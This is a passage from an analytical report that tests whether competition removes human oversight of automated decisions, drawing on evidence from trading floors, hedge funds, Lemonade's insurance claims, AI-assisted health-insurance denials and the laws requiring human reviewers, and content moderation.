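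NYSE's survival is evidence against the strongest version of the competition claim, that an organization that keeps people cannot compete. But the evidence is weaker because NYSE was partly shielded from competition. The exchange where a company lists its shares attracts nearly all the orders for the closing auction, and NYSE's rules reserved most of the last ten minutes for the brokers. Some of the brokers' work survived because other traders had no alternative.

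The long decline in the number of brokers also shows that being useful did not save their jobs. Venkataraman's *Automated Versus Floor Trading* (2001) compared similar companies in the late 1990s and found that, after controlling for other differences, trading cost about 14 basis points more on the automated Paris exchange than on the New York floor. Most of New York's brokers still disappeared over the following decades, as computers got better and trading moved to them.

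Futures exchanges went further. In July 2015, after customers had left and volume had fallen for years, CME Group closed most of its futures pits, where traders shouted and signalled their orders. Gousgounis and Onur (2016) found no definitive effect on trading costs in the electronic market for most commodities, though costs seemed to rise for lumber. In Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, Cboe's Ed Tilly said that customers, not managers, would close his exchange's floor by no longer finding its brokers useful. Customers driving out floor trading is close to what the competition claim predicts, except that CME owned both the pits and the electronic market that replaced them. CME changed its own practice and survived, so the pits are a case of change within a firm under pressure from customers.

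### Hedge funds run by people and by rules

Hedge funds allow a comparison across thousands of organizations. In a discretionary fund, people decide what to buy and sell from day to day. In a systematic fund, a computer follows rules with little or no daily human intervention.

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared funds run by human managers with automated funds, using a database of more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. They sorted the funds by searching their descriptions for words such as "algorithm", "computer" and "model". They then calculated each group's risk-adjusted return, after fees, by removing the part of its return that an investor could have earned from well-known strategies, such as holding the whole stock market or buying shares that had recently gone up.

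| | Systematic macro | Discretionary macro | Systematic equity | Discretionary equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted return per year | 4.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Volatility of that return | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Return per unit of volatility | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Among macro funds, which bet on things like currencies, bonds and commodities, systematic funds look far ahead of human-run ones until their returns are adjusted for their greater volatility. The difference of 3.3 points a year also falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (the t-statistic is 1.66, and the usual threshold is about 2). Among equity funds, the two groups performed about equally. Most of the research team worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so they had a commercial interest in showing that such funds do well. However, they did not claim that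 systematic funds are intrinsically better.

Risk-adjusted returns depended much more on the choice of manager than on whether people or rules made the decisions. Within each style, a fund at the 75th percentile beat one at the 25th by between 5.9 and 10.5 percentage points a year. Competition on returns would therefore have removed bad managers of both kinds long before it removed human managers as a group.

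Returns also did not determine which funds got the money. At the end of 2014, systematic funds were 31% of hedge funds but managed only 26% of the assets. Harvey and colleagues report that some investors, including some of the largest in the world, avoided systematic funds partly or entirely. They attribute this to algorithm aversion, a distrust of automated decisions that psychologists have found in experiments. If they are right, investors' distrust protected human managers from automated rivals that performed about as well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition removes human oversight. But one year's shares don't show which kind of fund was growing. Harvey and colleagues included closed funds so that failures would not drop out of the average returns, but they did not compare how often each kind of fund closed or how money moved between them.

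The comparison also sorts funds by who makes the decisions rather than who checks them. A systematic fund with a human on the loop, meaning a manager who watches the model and can switch it off, therefore falls in the same category as a fund where nobody is watching. Many discretionary funds were already investing in machine learning by 2017, and Harvey and colleagues expected the line between discretionary and systematic funds to blur.

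### Analysts and an AI analyst

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, compared stock analysts with a machine-learning model at forecasting share prices, and then tested the two together. Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of a share's price in 12 months. The researchers trained the model to make the same forecasts from public information available at the time, such as company accounts, the text of company filings and economic statistics. Their sample contained about 948,000 forecasts by more than 11,000 analysts.

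The model was closer to the actual price than the analyst in 55.9% of cases between 2001 and 2018. Much of this advantage came from predictable biases in the analysts' forecasts. When the researchers used software to remove those biases, the analysts' forecasts beat the model 48.2% of the time, up from 44.2%, which closes about 69% of the gap to 50%. Analysts did better on small companies, companies in financial distress and companies whose value lies in assets such as brands and patents, while the model did better when there was a lot of public information to process.

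A model that also received the analysts' forecasts was more accurate than the model alone in 55.8% of cases, and it beat 57.8% of the analysts' own forecasts, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also avoided 32.2% of the extreme errors made by the model alone, while introducing few new ones. An error counted as extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' recent errors on the same company. Reviewers are supposed to prevent such errors, so the figure gives a hint of how much a well-informed person might add to d, the share of errors caught, where mistakes are large.

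However, no one reviewed the model's forecasts. The analysts wrote their own without seeing the model's output, and the software set how much weight theirs received. An experiment on oversight would have shown each of the model's forecasts to an analyst who could reject it, and counted how often the rejections were right. Analysts might do worse at reviewing than their own forecasts suggest, because automation bias could lead them to accept the model's mistakes.

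The results also come from models that predate today's AI systems. Cao and colleagues supported their optimism with the example of chess, writing that a player with a computer still had an advantage over a computer alone. They cited a 2016 book and a 2020 magazine article for this claim. Even if people improve on what software can do alone at one level of ability, they may add nothing once the software gets better.

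Changes inside the brokerage firms are more useful evidence about competition. In recent years, data sellers began offering new sources, such as satellite pictures of shops' car parks, that only machine learning can process at scale. Cao and colleagues found that analysts covering the affected companies then improved relative to the model, mainly at firms that had hired people with AI skills. That gives a brokerage a reason to buy AI and, for now, to keep its analysts.

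An investment fund has less reason to employ analysts. It can buy brokerages' forecasts from databases like the one the researchers used, feed them to its own model, and get much of the benefit of human judgment without any analysts on staff.

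## Home and motor insurance claims

Home and motor insurance are a closer test of the competition claim than fund management, because software can take over decisions about customers that people used to make. Traditionally, a claims adjuster checks each claim and decides how much the insurer owes. Some insurers now let software settle some claims without an adjuster. If the competition claim is right, these insurers should be taking business from those that still send every claim to a person.

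The main automated entrant is Lemonade, a US company that sells renters, homeowners, pet, car and life insurance, mostly through chatbots.

### The path of a claim

Suppose a thief takes a $900 laptop from a customer's flat. Her policy has a $250 deductible, the part of each loss she pays herself.

1. She reports the theft, which insurers call the first notice of loss.
2. The insurer checks her cover. The policy must have been in force that day and must include theft.
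3. It scores the claim for signs of fraud, such as a policy she bought the day before.
4. It estimates the loss. A receipt is enough for a laptop, so the insurer owes her $650. Software can estimate the damage to a dented car from photographs, but someone usually has to visit a burned kitchen.
5. It pays her or refers the claim to an adjuster.

Straight-through processing removes the person from all five steps. If software handles the first four and an adjuster decides the fifth, a human is still in the loop.

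Lemonade says in its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, that its claims bot takes the first report of a claim without human help 96% of the time, but that only about 55% of claims are automated from start to finish. In roughly four claims out of ten, a bot took the report and an employee dealt with the claim afterwards. Lemonade has kept human review for claims that the bot has no authority to settle or that raise a concern. The bot refers these to an adjuster, whom it chooses by specialty, qualifications and workload.

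### Why small payments go first

The inequality from the first section explains which claims an insurer automates first. Suppose software wrongly pays 2% of claims, an adjuster would catch 40% of those mistakes, and a check costs $25. On a $300 claim, the check saves $2.40 on average, so the insurer is better off without it. On a $60,000 claim, it saves $480 on average, so it is worthwhile even if a site visit raises the cost to $300. A $25 check breaks even on a claim of $3,125.

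Large claims more often involve injuries, unusual damage or an argument over who was at fault, so the software's error rate is also likely to be higher for them.

Insurers have people handle disputed claims for a different reason, which is that customers can fight a wrong refusal. If customers never did, insurers would save money on wrong refusals and have little financial reason to review them carefully. A customer whose house has flooded knows exactly what she has lost, and she can complain to a regulator, sue or tell her neighbors. A customer who is paid in full has nothing to complain about. Home and motor insurers therefore have some reason to keep people reviewing refusals even where no law requires it, as some laws now do in health insurance.

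### Lemonade's results

The figures in this table come from Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025) and *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026). Premium in force is the yearly value of all current policies. The gross loss ratio is the share of premium spent on claims and on handling them.

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2.31 million | 2.87 million | 3.31 million |
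| Premium in force | $889 million | $1,158 million | $1,434 million |
| Claims-handling cost, as a share of premium | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Gross loss ratio | 73% | 62% | 60% |
| Premium retained after a year | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Net loss for the quarter | $68 million | $38 million | $43 million |

Software replaced human work. Between 2022 and 2025, Lemonade's claims department shrank while the number of claims grew to more than two and a half times its 2022 level. By the third quarter of 2026, the whole company had 1,321 employees, slightly fewer than four years earlier, according to Benzinga's *Lemonade Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Over the same four years, premium in force grew from $609 million to $1.55 billion.

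Lemonade puts the industry's average claims-handling cost at about 9% of premium, four percentage points above its own. At that difference, it saved about $13 million in the second quarter of 2026, only about a fifth of the $64 million it spent on advertising to win new customers.

Some of the four-point gap may have little to do with automation. Lemonade handles a different mix of claims from the industry, and its own handling cost for car insurance, where claims are more complicated, is 7%. The ratio also falls when prices rise, because a $20 handling cost is 5% of a $400 premium but only 4% of a $500 one. Lemonade replies that its advantage does not come from product mix, since the cost has fallen in every line it sells. That is good evidence that Lemonade has become more efficient, but it doesn't show how far ahead Lemonade is of a similar insurer.

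The loss ratio is even weaker evidence for automated claims. It fell by 11 points between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, but cheaper handling accounts for only about two points. The rest came from paying out less in claims for each dollar of premium, which depends on prices, the weather and which customers an insurer accepts. The 60% in the table is also low partly because earlier claims turned out cheaper than Lemonade had expected. MarketBeat's *Lemonade Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that this improved the ratio by seven points, so it would otherwise have been 67%. In the third quarter of 2026 the reported ratio rose to 65%, according to Zacks' *Compared to Estimates, Lemonade (LMND) Q3 Earnings* (2026).

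Lemonade has also never made an annual profit. EMARKETER's *Lemonade keeps growing as it leans into its AI strategy* reports a 2025 loss of $165.5 million on revenue of $737.9 million. The company expects its first positive quarter at the end of 2026, but by a measure that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and the shares it gives employees. An unprofitable insurer can take customers from profitable ones as long as investors fund its losses, so growth is a poor substitute for survival when testing the competition claim.

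### Has Lemonade taken business from insurers with adjusters?

Lemonade has so far taken very little business compared with the size of the largest insurers. It added about $390 million of premium in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and it describes many leading incumbents as at least ten times its size. If all of that premium had come from one insurer exactly ten times as large, that insurer would have lost about 3% of its business. Spread over many rivals, the loss would be hard to notice.

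Established companies still lead the market. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) lists seven companies that were among the ten largest US insurers in both home and motor in 2024: State Farm, Allstate, Farmers, Liberty Mutual, Travelers, American Family and USAA. None of them is a young company built around automated claims.

Even the business that Lemonade did win is hard to credit to its claims software, because Lemonade differs from these companies in many other ways. Its largest line is pet insurance, which made up more than $500 million of its $1.33 billion in premium in early 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Lemonade Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Car insurance was only about $187 million at the end of 2025 (Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q4 Net Loss of $21.7M as Customer Count Grows*, 2026). Paying a vet's bill is much easier to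 automate than settling a crash in which two drivers blame each other, and Lemonade says its rates of instant settlement have risen in pet and renters insurance in particular. The 55% figure covers all its lines, so the share for home and car claims alone is probably lower.

Lemonade competes most directly with companies like State Farm and Progressive in car insurance, where its premium grew by 63% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. On the earnings call, its executives linked this growth to sales to existing customers, launches in new states and more competitive prices. Tesla owners who saw a price that took self-driving into account were about 2.2 times as likely to buy as car customers in general. A driver who switches insurer for a lower price may not know whether a person or an AI will handle a claim.

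Reinsurance and outside financing also complicate the comparison. An insurer can pay a reinsurer to take a share of its premiums and claims, and Lemonade has been passing on a smaller share. This is the main reason its revenue rose 79% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 while its premium in force rose only 32%, so revenue overstates how fast the business grew. Lemonade also pays for much of its advertising with outside money. Under a new agreement, the reinsurer Hannover Re will provide up to $250 million for growth at a cost of about 9.8% a year. An older insurer with the same claims software but no such financing might have grown much more slowly.

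The comparison therefore supports the first premise of the competition claim better than the second. For simple payments, a reviewer's wages can exceed the money the reviewer saves, and at Lemonade this has been true for a growing number of claims. But none of this evidence shows that an insurer loses customers because it kept its adjusters.

Established insurers could still come under pressure to automate. If an insurer earns five cents of profit on each dollar of premium, saving another four cents on claims handling would nearly double its profit. It could get much of that saving by automating its own small payments, even before any customers left for Lemonade. Human review of those claims would then disappear within the established insurers, which would remain the market leaders.

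### What established insurers told regulators

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state insurance regulators, has asked insurers how they use AI. It surveyed 193 motor insurers (Gaffney, 2022, *2021 Private Passenger Auto Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*) and 194 home insurers (Gaffney, 2023, *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*).

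In motor insurance, 96 companies used AI to give adjusters information, 58 to decide who should handle a claim and 50 to help set the settlement amount. According to Hilton, in *NAIC survey*, only nine used it to approve claims and none to deny them.

Home insurers were more cautious. Although 54% used AI to handle claims, only two companies used it to determine a settlement amount, and a couple were researching how it might approve or deny claims. The most common uses were sorting incoming claims and subrogation, or recovering the money from whoever caused the damage. Most of the models for these tasks supported a person's decision rather than replacing it.

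The same home insurers were much more willing to remove people from underwriting, the decision about whom to insure. Gaffney reports that 91 of them used AI there, mainly to refuse applicants or inform refusals and to check policy details. About half of the underwriting models ran automatically. This contrast fits the first section's rule about visible and expensive mistakes, because a refused applicant, unlike a policyholder with a refused claim, has no contract or loss to point to. The contrast could also have other explanations, such as underwriting's greater reliance on standardized data.

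These surveys probably understate automation. They covered only what the NAIC called more advanced models, so a simple rule for paying every windscreen claim below a set amount might not have counted. They also counted companies rather than claims, so a company that automates one claim in a hundred counted the same as one that automates half. The surveys also predate most of the AI that insurers can buy today.

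### Errors, fraud and customers who leave

There is little independent evidence on whether automated claims decisions are more accurate than an adjuster's. The loss ratio doesn't show this, because paying fraudulent claims raises it and wrongly refusing honest ones lowers it, so an insurer that did both could report an ordinary figure. Lemonade warns investors in its annual report that its algorithms might overpay claims, but the warning doesn't show how often this happens.

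The NAIC surveys show how insurers use fraud models but not how much money the models save. Most of the models flagged suspicious claims for further investigation. Cole and colleagues add that some insurers use them to find low-risk claims to pay quickly. A fraud model can therefore determine whether an adjuster reviews a claim.

This can be unfair even when the insurer employs plenty of adjusters. Black policyholders have sued State Farm, alleging that its algorithms led to racial disparities in how it processed claims. The plaintiffs said that a white neighbor with similar roof damage had a significantly different experience. The alleged disparities arise before an adjuster decides anything. An adjuster who reviews only the claims that software has marked as suspicious cannot correct how the software selects them.

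Lemonade's retention figures don't measure what customers think of automated claims either. The share of premium it kept after a year fell from 87% to 85% between 2024 and 2025, but Lemonade attributed most of the fall to policies it chose not to renew. The measure also rises when continuing customers pay more. A better test would follow customers with similar claims, some settled by software and some by an adjuster, and compare how many in each group renewed.

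Regulators are starting to ask for better evidence about the human role in the process. At a meeting in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, said that when companies were asked how they control AI, they most consistently answered that a human is in the loop. According to the minutes, in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he heard this mostly in conversation and had seen little documentation. He also said that insurers were mostly still in early pilots with AI agents, which could in principle route and pay claims by themselves.

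Imsirovic's own standard was closer to effective oversight. He said a company should be able to produce a case in which someone changed a system's result or stopped the process. One such case would show that oversight can work, though an insurer that handles thousands of claims would need to count such cases to show that it usually does. Cole and colleagues want regulators to encourage insurers to record their systems' error rates, and propose that insurers disclose their AI use every year. Twelve states spent much of 2026 testing a questionnaire on insurers' AI risks, and the NAIC hoped to adopt the questionnaire that autumn.

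## Health insurance denials and the laws that require a human reviewer

Health insurers decide whether to pay for treatment that a patient may need soon, so a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health as well as their finances. A growing number of US states require a person to be involved when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds. The effects of these laws can help show whether a legal duty keeps human oversight effective or only ensures that a person signs the form.

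In prior authorization, a health insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Insurers can also review care that is under way, such as a nursing home stay, or a bill that arrives afterwards. A review of whether care is medically necessary is usually called utilization review, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy nonprofit. An adverse determination is a decision to deny, reduce or delay coverage on medical grounds.

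KFF cites an NAIC survey of 93 insurers in 16 states that found 84% used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance business. The figure covers uses from disease management to prior authorization, so it doesn't show how many insurers let software deny coverage.

### Why approvals are easier to automate

For years, insurers have used simple decision rules to approve treatment. As with home and motor claims, customers have no reason to dispute an approval, and if the software approves too much, the insurer loses its own money and so has a strong reason to fix the software.

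Suppose software reviews requests for a $2,000 procedure. If it wrongly approves 20 of them, the insurer loses $40,000. If it wrongly denies 20, the insurer keeps $40,000 that it owed. A doctor who caught eight of those wrong denials would cost the insurer $16,000 in procedures, plus the doctor's wages. So L, the firm's own loss per error in the first section's inequality, is negative for a wrong denial unless the patient appeals, sues or changes insurer.

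Many patients do none of these things. A patient with back pain may not know whether the insurer was right to call an injection unnecessary, so she may be less sure of what she lost than a customer whose laptop is gone. Many Americans also get their insurance through an employer and cannot easily switch insurers.

Competition could make the problem worse. An insurer that corrects more of its wrong denials pays for more treatment, so it has to charge more or earn less. Buyers can easily compare prices but not how carefully each insurer reviews its denials.

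### Cigna and the one-second review

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software called PxDx to check whether a procedure fits the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed the resulting denials in batches, spending about a second on each.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna, alleging that it used an algorithm called PxDx to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx.

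The court has not decided who is right. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue but found that none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed them to amend those claims. He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 by agreement between the two sides (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026), which left two named plaintiffs. Later that month, both sides asked the court for more time (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

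If ProPublica's figure is right, doctors could not have read the medical records in the second or so they spent on each case, so their signatures would have satisfied a rule without catching any mistakes. At an assumed wage of $180 an hour, a one-second review costs 5 cents and a five-minute review costs $15. For 300,000 denials, the totals would be $15,000 and $4.5 million.

Even $4.5 million is a small amount for an insurer of Cigna's size, so paying doctors to read the files would hardly have put it out of business. The treatments that careful doctors would have approved could cost Cigna much more than the doctors' wages. The case is therefore a poor fit for the usual version of the competition claim, in which organizations drop human reviewers for being slow and expensive.

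### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide benefits under Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Patients allege that UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict in place of doctors to stop covering care in skilled nursing facilities, where people often recover after a hospital stay. The software's estimates include how long a patient will need to stay.

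UnitedHealth denies this. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it describes how its subsidiary naviHealth reviews a stay:

1. nH Predict estimates the length of the stay and the help the patient will need afterwards.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the case, but can set a different one.
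3. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more time or refers the case to a doctor.
4. The doctor decides whether the stay still meets Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict.

Coordinators can approve care but not deny it. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these doctors. It also says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023.

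Even on this account, the software can influence denials. A doctor can end a stay only after somebody refers it, and the software's estimate helps determine when a coordinator first asks whether the patient should leave. If the estimate is too short, the review could come early and end in a denial by a doctor who has never seen the estimate. The number of doctors isn't enough to determine how often this happens without evidence of how long they spend on a case and how often they disagree with a coordinator's referral.

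The strongest figure against UnitedHealth comes from a Senate investigation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the investigators reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and software on the same date, so we cannot tell from this figure which of them caused the increase. The denial rate also does not measure how many of the denials were wrong.

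Several of the patients' claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. Their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer's promise can therefore create a duty of human review, but the insurer could remove the promise from next year's documents if no law required it.

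In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how it evaluated and paid the people who recommend care, and how much it expected to save. It did not order UnitedHealth to release the source code. The savings documents may show whether the company wanted to cut costs, but that would not prove that rivals forced it to. In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) reset the deadlines for evidence on whether the case can become a class action. The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors.

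### What state laws require

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny coverage as not medically necessary. The law also requires AI tools to take the patient's own medical history into account, and requires insurers to review the tools periodically and open them to inspection, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

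Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025 with laws against using AI to deny care on medical grounds. Arizona's law requires a health care provider to independently review a request before the insurer denies it, rather than just sign the denial. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can inspect an automated system at any time, and Maryland limits how insurers use patients' data.

The table compares four laws from 2026, as described in National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

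| | Who must be involved in a denial | Limit on relying on AI | What insurers must disclose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | A licensed doctor or other health professional decides | The reviewer must consider the patient's history, the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation | The reviewer's credentials, and each year the share of denials that AI aided | June 11, 2026 |
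| Iowa | A qualified reviewer or a clinical peer decides | AI cannot be the sole basis | The reviewer's qualifications, to the provider only; nothing specific to AI | July 1, 2026 |
| Utah | The person who makes the denial | That person must use independent medical judgment | AI use, to the state and on the insurer's website | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | A clinical peer takes part in the review | AI cannot supersede the peer's judgment | Nothing explicit to patients or providers | January 1, 2027 |

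Indiana's 2026 law mainly concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. An insurer may not use AI alone to downcode a claim on medical grounds unless an employee or contractor first reads the patient's medical record, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Insurers must disclose when they use AI to downcode a claim or refuse prior authorization. The law also bars doctors and hospitals from submitting AI-generated claims that nobody has checked.

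A Colorado law requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends a denial, and that decision cannot be based solely on data about groups of patients. Representative Sheila Lieder, one of the law's sponsors, says in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* that insurers may still use AI to speed up approvals.

A law against using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is easy to satisfy formally, because a reviewer who looks at the software's recommendation, glances at the file and signs has arguably added a second basis. Utah requires independent judgment, which makes such a cursory review harder to defend, and Washington lists what the reviewer must consider, which gives an auditor something to check. But none of the provisions in the table sets a minimum time for a review or requires insurers to report how often reviewers overrule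 the software. An Oklahoma bill that was still pending in July 2026 would require a professional to review each decision, but not to think independently of the AI.

These laws also leave many people out. Most workers with employer insurance are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. KFF notes that federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules and would probably override state AI laws on claims review. The state laws don't necessarily cover denials on other grounds, such as that the policy excludes the treatment.

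Congress could weaken the laws further. The Trump administration has proposed national AI standards that would override "cumbersome" state laws, although it says states should keep general powers to protect consumers. If Congress removed the requirement for human review this way, insurers could drop their reviewers even if they had lost no customers to rivals.

### Florida's failed bill

In 2026, the Florida House passed a bill that would have required human review of every claim denial, but it failed in the Senate. Its sponsor, Representative Hillary Cassel, wanted a qualified person to verify any information from AI before an insurer refused a claim.

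IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reported that insurers argued AI makes claims handling more efficient while still following state rules, and that they remain legally responsible for decisions whether or not they use AI. The efficiency argument is reasonable for simple payments. According to Mondaq, the bill would also have barred insurers from paying claims on the basis of AI alone, which would have required human checks where they may cost more than they save.

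The argument about legal responsibility is weaker for denials, because responsibility makes an insurer careful only if patients can find out that a denial was wrong and challenge it. The cases against Cigna and UnitedHealth have each lasted about three years without a ruling on what the insurers did, and several claims failed for reasons unrelated to whether anyone had read the patients' files. An insurer that expects few appeals and slow lawsuits could be fully responsible under the law and still save money by reviewing badly.

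### Medicare's rules and the WISeR pilot

Medicare Advantage insurers may use AI to help make decisions, for example by predicting how long a patient will stay in care. They cannot rely on it alone to decide whether care is medically necessary, according to Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024). They must consider the individual patient, and a health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

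Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, rarely required doctors to get approval in advance, known as prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot in six states to expand its use, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. CMS hired six technology companies to review requests for procedures it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Providers can skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

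CMS wants the pilot to approve requests automatically wherever possible but requires a human clinician to review every denial, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. When one vendor, Innovaccer, could not finish its software on time, it told CMS it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, says the share is up to 25%. It also reports that CMS's actuary warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible.

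A company loses its payment for a denial if the patient or provider wins on appeal, and CMS audits decisions and can remove inaccurate companies from the pilot. But a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Suppose a company earns 25% of the saving on a $1,000 procedure. A denial brings in $250 and an approval brings in nothing. If one denial in ten is overturned, the average payment per denial falls to $225, and a 10% quality penalty reduces it to about $203. Unless appeals are common or CMS removes the company, denying still pays much more than approving.

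CMS has no competitor in traditional Medicare that could force it to set up WISeR this way. It created the incentive through a contract, which suggests that a payment formula can pressure human reviewers even without competition. But WISeR added advance review to procedures that mostly had none before and required a person to approve each denial, so it is not an example of an agency removing human oversight.

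### Early results from WISeR

The first months went badly. EFF reports that two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes CMS letters to four of the six companies about problems that included backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. Genzeon, which covers New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, despite a three-day deadline. It accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Another company, Zyter, blamed technical problems and a rushed start.

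Patients also waited longer. At the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics, approvals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three before the pilot, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Cantwell is a Democrat, and Senate Democrats have tried to end the pilot, but the figures come from the medical system itself.

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from two public health researchers, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. This is a difference-in-differences design, like that of the trading-floor study. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to other states, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. According to TechTarget's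 *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, services that did not need approval showed no significant change. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the decline.

The study measures how much care patients received, so it cannot separate denials from delays or from requests that doctors never made. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also compares care with and without prior authorization, so it doesn't show whether AI reviews requests better or worse than people do.

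The numbers also don't show what the human clinicians contributed. TechTarget reports that critics worry busy clinicians will defer to the software, and that EFF considers a human in the loop "probably not enough" without the time and authority to overrule it. CMS could test this by publishing how often clinicians approved requests that the software had marked for denial. The pilot's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it, and the law that funds the pilot expires on December 11.

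### Have the mandates changed denials?

The spread of these laws is evidence against the simple claim that competition eliminates human review as soon as software can replace it. Many insurers also voluntarily pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions, which they would be unlikely to do if such reviews put them at a serious disadvantage. However, a joint pledge limits that disadvantage because rivals make the same promise, and keeping it costs little if each review can take a second.

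We don't yet know whether these laws have made patients better off. No published study seems to compare denial, appeal or reversal rates before and after a state introduced its mandate. Several of the laws took effect only in 2026, and two of those in the table start in 2027. These staggered dates could eventually make a good comparison possible.

The figures available so far are much cruder. Initial prior authorization denials at the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health rose by 7% in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*. This is the chain's own count, and it doesn't separate states with a mandate from states without one. A mandate could also work without reducing denials, if reviewers correct wrongful denials while insurers ask more questions elsewhere.

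Washington's annual reports will help a little by showing how many denials involved AI. But if AI aided 60% of an insurer's denials, doctors could have checked each recommendation carefully or signed them all without checking. To tell the difference, the state would need to know how many of the software's proposed denials the doctors rejected, and how many of the denials they signed were later overturned on appeal.

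## Content moderation on large platforms

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules or the law and deciding what to do about them. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok carry far more posts than people could review, so software has done most of this work for years. The human oversight at stake is having a person decide doubtful cases and answer users who complain.

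When a platform wrongly deletes a post, the customer bears most of the harm, as when an insurer wrongly refuses a health claim. The platform loses very little by the mistake, though it doesn't profit from it as an insurer might.

### From detection to appeal

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of a wounded protester.

1. Software scans the photograph, or another user reports it.
2. If the software is confident that the photograph breaks the rule on graphic violence, it deletes the post. If it is unsure, it sends the post to a human reviewer, who often works for a contractor.
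3. The platform may record a strike against her. After enough strikes, it disables her account.
4. She appeals, and a person or another piece of software looks at the case again.

Software can also take people out of the second step by approving posts. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses large language models to clear posts from the review queue when the company is sure they break no rule.

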